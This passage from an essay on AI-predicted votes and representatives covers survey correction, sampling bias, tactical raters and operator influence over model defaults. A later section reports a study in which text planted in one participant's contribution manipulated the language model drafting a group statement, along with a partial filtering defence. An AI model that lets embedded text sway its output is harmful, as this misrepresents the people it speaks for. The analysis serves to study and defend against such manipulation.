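With the best weight on the predictions, combining them with $n$ real votes gives an estimate about as precise as $n/(1-R^2)$ real votes alone would, where $R$ is the correlation between predicted and real votes. The example's $R^2$ of 0.41 is generous. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. When estimating averages, statistical models trained on survey answers added the equivalent of about 7 to 12% more respondents, and language models added less. The gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health.

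Wei and Zhu predicted answers from the kind of facts a census records, so models of individual raters might do better. With the correlation of 0.590 found in the German panel, adding predictions to 400 votes would be worth about 210 extra votes, but with the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found on new subjects, it would be worth only 16. These figures are only a rough guide because the two studies measured various kinds of survey answers, but they suggest that a group voting on a new subject would gain little by adding predictions to its sample.

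### What the sample must be like

The correction works only under certain conditions:

- The operator chooses members at random from the group whose support it wants to know, and they reply.
- They answer the same question that the models answered.
- The models have not learned from the votes used to correct them. Otherwise the gap will look too small, although the operator can avoid this by training on one part of the sample and correcting with another.

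Non-replies are probably the hardest source of error to avoid. Suppose 60% of people support A, and A's supporters are twice as likely to reply as B's. The real votes alone would then put A's support at 75%. The corrected estimate would be closer, at about 65%, because the predictions also cover the people who did not reply. But it would still be five points too high, and its calculated margin of error would not account for this bias.

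A correction for the whole group can also produce misleading estimates for its parts. Suppose support is 60% in both halves of a city, but the models predict 34% in the north and 54% in the south. Adding the average gap of 16 points to each prediction gives 50% and 70%, which suggests a division that does not exist. Mozer shows that collecting more real votes does not remove this kind of bias. The operator would have to correct each half separately, with fewer real votes for each.

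The correction also doesn't fix individual votes. If the sampled members rank all the options, the operator can use it to adjust an option's average Borda score, but not to identify which of the other members' models were wrong. A rule such as Perpetual Consensus, which keeps a running weight for each voter, requires that information.

In a large group, polling a sample of members on each question may add little work for each member. If 400 of 10,000 members vote on each question, each member votes on one question in 25 on average. The food charity had only 23 models, so it could not get a useful sample for each donation. It could instead send its raters a random selection of past donations to rank, and look for types of recipient that the models consistently underrated.

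Even a small sample costs money. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) describes how to use real survey answers to calculate error margins for polls of AI agents about data centre projects. The researchers skipped this step because the work was preliminary and they lacked the money. Instead, they compared their results with an existing national poll.

### Adding predictions without a correction

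The Brazilian experiment combined real and predicted choices more simply. It counted both as votes, without estimating the average gap between them. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) first published the result described earlier, that predicted choices greatly improved the estimate from a sample of 13 people.

In the example with 10,000 voters, adding 9,600 predictions to 400 real votes in this way would give A about 44.6%, so A would still lose. The method helped in Brazil because a sample of 13 people is so unreliable that even biased predictions can improve it. As a sample grows, its random error shrinks but the predictions' bias remains, which fits the smaller improvement when the sample was a quarter of the participants.

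The predictions reflected more than party loyalty. Gudiño and colleagues compared them with a rule that assumes left-wing participants always prefer proposals from Lula's programme and right-wing participants always prefer Bolsonaro's. The language models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case where the rule makes no prediction.

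However, some models often changed their answer when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and in some cases they were consistent less than 70% of the time. Whoever sets the order of the options could therefore influence the result. An operator can guard against this by asking each question in both orders and having the model abstain if the answers differ. The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are now old, but the check adds only one query per question, so it is practical with any model.

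In the 2026 thesis that followed, Gudiño-Rosero is more cautious about modelling citizens. Detailed political profiles could help someone monitor or manipulate people, and citizens who trust their twins may stop following the issues. As an alternative, Gudiño-Rosero modelled political parties from public records, building agents for Swiss members of parliament from their speeches, votes and documents. These agents drafted joint statements but did not cast votes. By the agents' own ratings, the drafts usually covered more of a party's range of views than its press releases did. The advantage was less consistent for socially conservative parties.

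For those who still want to model citizens, Gudiño-Rosero recommends letting people control their own models and data, and collecting as little personal data as possible. Collecting less data can make predictions less accurate, because they depend on relevant personal answers.

### Raters who mislead their models

A rater who knows that today's answers will decide later votes may answer tactically. Ordinary elections have the same weakness. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when at least three options can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences under any voting rule that has no dictator and doesn't use chance. In the earlier election with seven voters, b beat a by 9 points to 8 under the Borda count. If two of the four voters who ranked the options a, b, c had instead voted a, c, b, b would have fallen to 7 points and a would have won.

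Rater models make this tactic less precise. The rater has to mislead the model before knowing what the options will be, and the false answers affect every later decision. A volunteer who pretends to care only about distance may get shorter drives, but the model will then give no weight to need when two pantries are equally close. Systems that average the raters' weights are easier to manipulate, because a rater could decide every comparison on a single feature, which would make their choices more predictable and so give them more influence.

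Raters can also influence a result by telling their models less. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose how much to reveal to an AI representative. If Alice's preference is $\theta_A$ and the language model's default is $\mu$, her representative on average reports

$$\lambda\,\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\,\mu,$$

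where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The group adopts the average of the two reports. Each person wants a decision close to their own preference, but revealing more takes effort.

Suppose Alice and Bob are setting the budget for a club party, and the model's default is £500. With the cost of effort that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, and distances measured in hundreds of pounds, the result depends on whether the two agree:

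| What they want | Each person's $\lambda$ | Their representatives report | Decision | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want £800 | 2/3 | £700 and £700 | £700 | £800 |
| Alice wants £800, Bob £200 | 8/9 | £767 and £233 | £500 | £500 |

When they disagree, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the budget away. When they agree, each relies partly on the other to explain their shared view. The default then fills the gap that both left, and both end up with a smaller party than they wanted. A group of like-minded people with unusual tastes could therefore be poorly represented even if nobody lied.

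Chen and colleagues prove that nobody reveals everything, but this follows largely from their assumption that doing so would take infinite effort. Their more informative finding is that people reveal less when they agree. The analysis does not cover lying. If Alice could lie freely, she could claim to want £1,400 and pull the average up. In a larger group, using the median instead would remove the benefit of exaggerating, because a claim of £1,400 would count the same as any other claim above the median.

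### Influence over defaults, questions and wording

Whoever chooses the base model, the language model the representatives run on, also chooses the default. In the case where Alice and Bob agree, a third of each report comes from the default. If the operator quietly raised the default by £300 and both members kept revealing as much as before, the decision would rise by £100. In a large system, the same change would affect everyone's model at once and in the same direction. A company could change the default by accident when it replaces one language model with another.

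The choice of training questions can also change the result, as in the road safety example, and raters who answer every question honestly might not realise this. Gudiño and colleagues call for rules on open code and data. Such openness would let outsiders see the training questions and try others, but it would not show which set was right.

Other people can influence a model through the text it reads. Using opinions from a British experiment, Gudiño-Rosero tested what happens when one participant's contribution contains text meant to manipulate the language model that writes the group's joint statement. Text supporting the proposal turned 79% of previously ambiguous statements into agreement, and 58% of those that had expressed disagreement. The manipulation therefore worked best when opinion was closely balanced, which is also when it is most likely to change a decision.

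One defence filtered out suspicious text, reduced opinions to a fixed format, and trained the model to count positions before writing. In one small model, it cut the share of statements that shifted from 57.9% to 20.2%. But it also changed about 15% of statements when nobody had tried to manipulate them, and attackers who know how a filter works may find ways around it.

Using a separate model for each rater offers some protection against manipulation, because manipulative text in one person's answers affects only that person's model. But all the models read the proposals, so whoever writes a proposal could affect thousands of predicted votes with a few words. Comparing the predictions with a random sample of real votes would reveal this, unless the wording also swayed people.

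### Conditions for using predictions in policy

Accurate models can make manipulation easier. Someone with access to a population's rater models could test many versions of a proposal and publish the one that wins. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn of similar misuse in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*. A government could use a simulation of immigrants' behaviour to design better services, or to find the most effective way to exclude them. Luo and colleagues therefore propose three preconditions, which cover how officials use a simulation as well as how accurate it is.

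Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Records of how people behaved under discriminatory policies may reflect those policies, so a model that reproduces the records can still misrepresent what people want. Luo and colleagues propose comparing the results with the experiences that communities report, and stating which groups the model does not cover. Otherwise, a provisional estimate can enter the official record and become the baseline for later models.

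Second, the people a simulation represents should take part from the start, including in choosing the scenarios and the outcomes to measure. Asking them to comment on finished results is not enough. By this standard, the food charity's project did well with its volunteers and donors but failed with the people who eat the food.

Third, an identifiable person or body must answer for each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control the tests of its validity. Affected people also need a formal way to challenge both the model and how officials use it.

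Luo and colleagues doubt that ordinary accuracy tests can validate forecasts of policy, because nobody can observe the effects of a policy that was never adopted. Predicted votes are easier to check, since a sample of raters can be asked to vote. An independent body could require the operator to hand over all its predictions first, then draw the sample and collect the real votes. If the operator knew in advance who would be sampled, it could improve only those people's models and make the average gap between predicted and real votes look small.

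This test works only for the votes people would cast now, not for what they would decide after discussion. It also doesn't determine how large a gap should stop the models from voting, and Luo and colleagues' preconditions set no limit.

The third precondition requires more than a right to correct one's own model. Low and colleagues let Habermolt's users edit what their agents write, but a user who sees only one agent's opinions may not notice a default that shifts every agent's opinions. To challenge such a default, raters would need access to the combined results and a body with the power to suspend the system.
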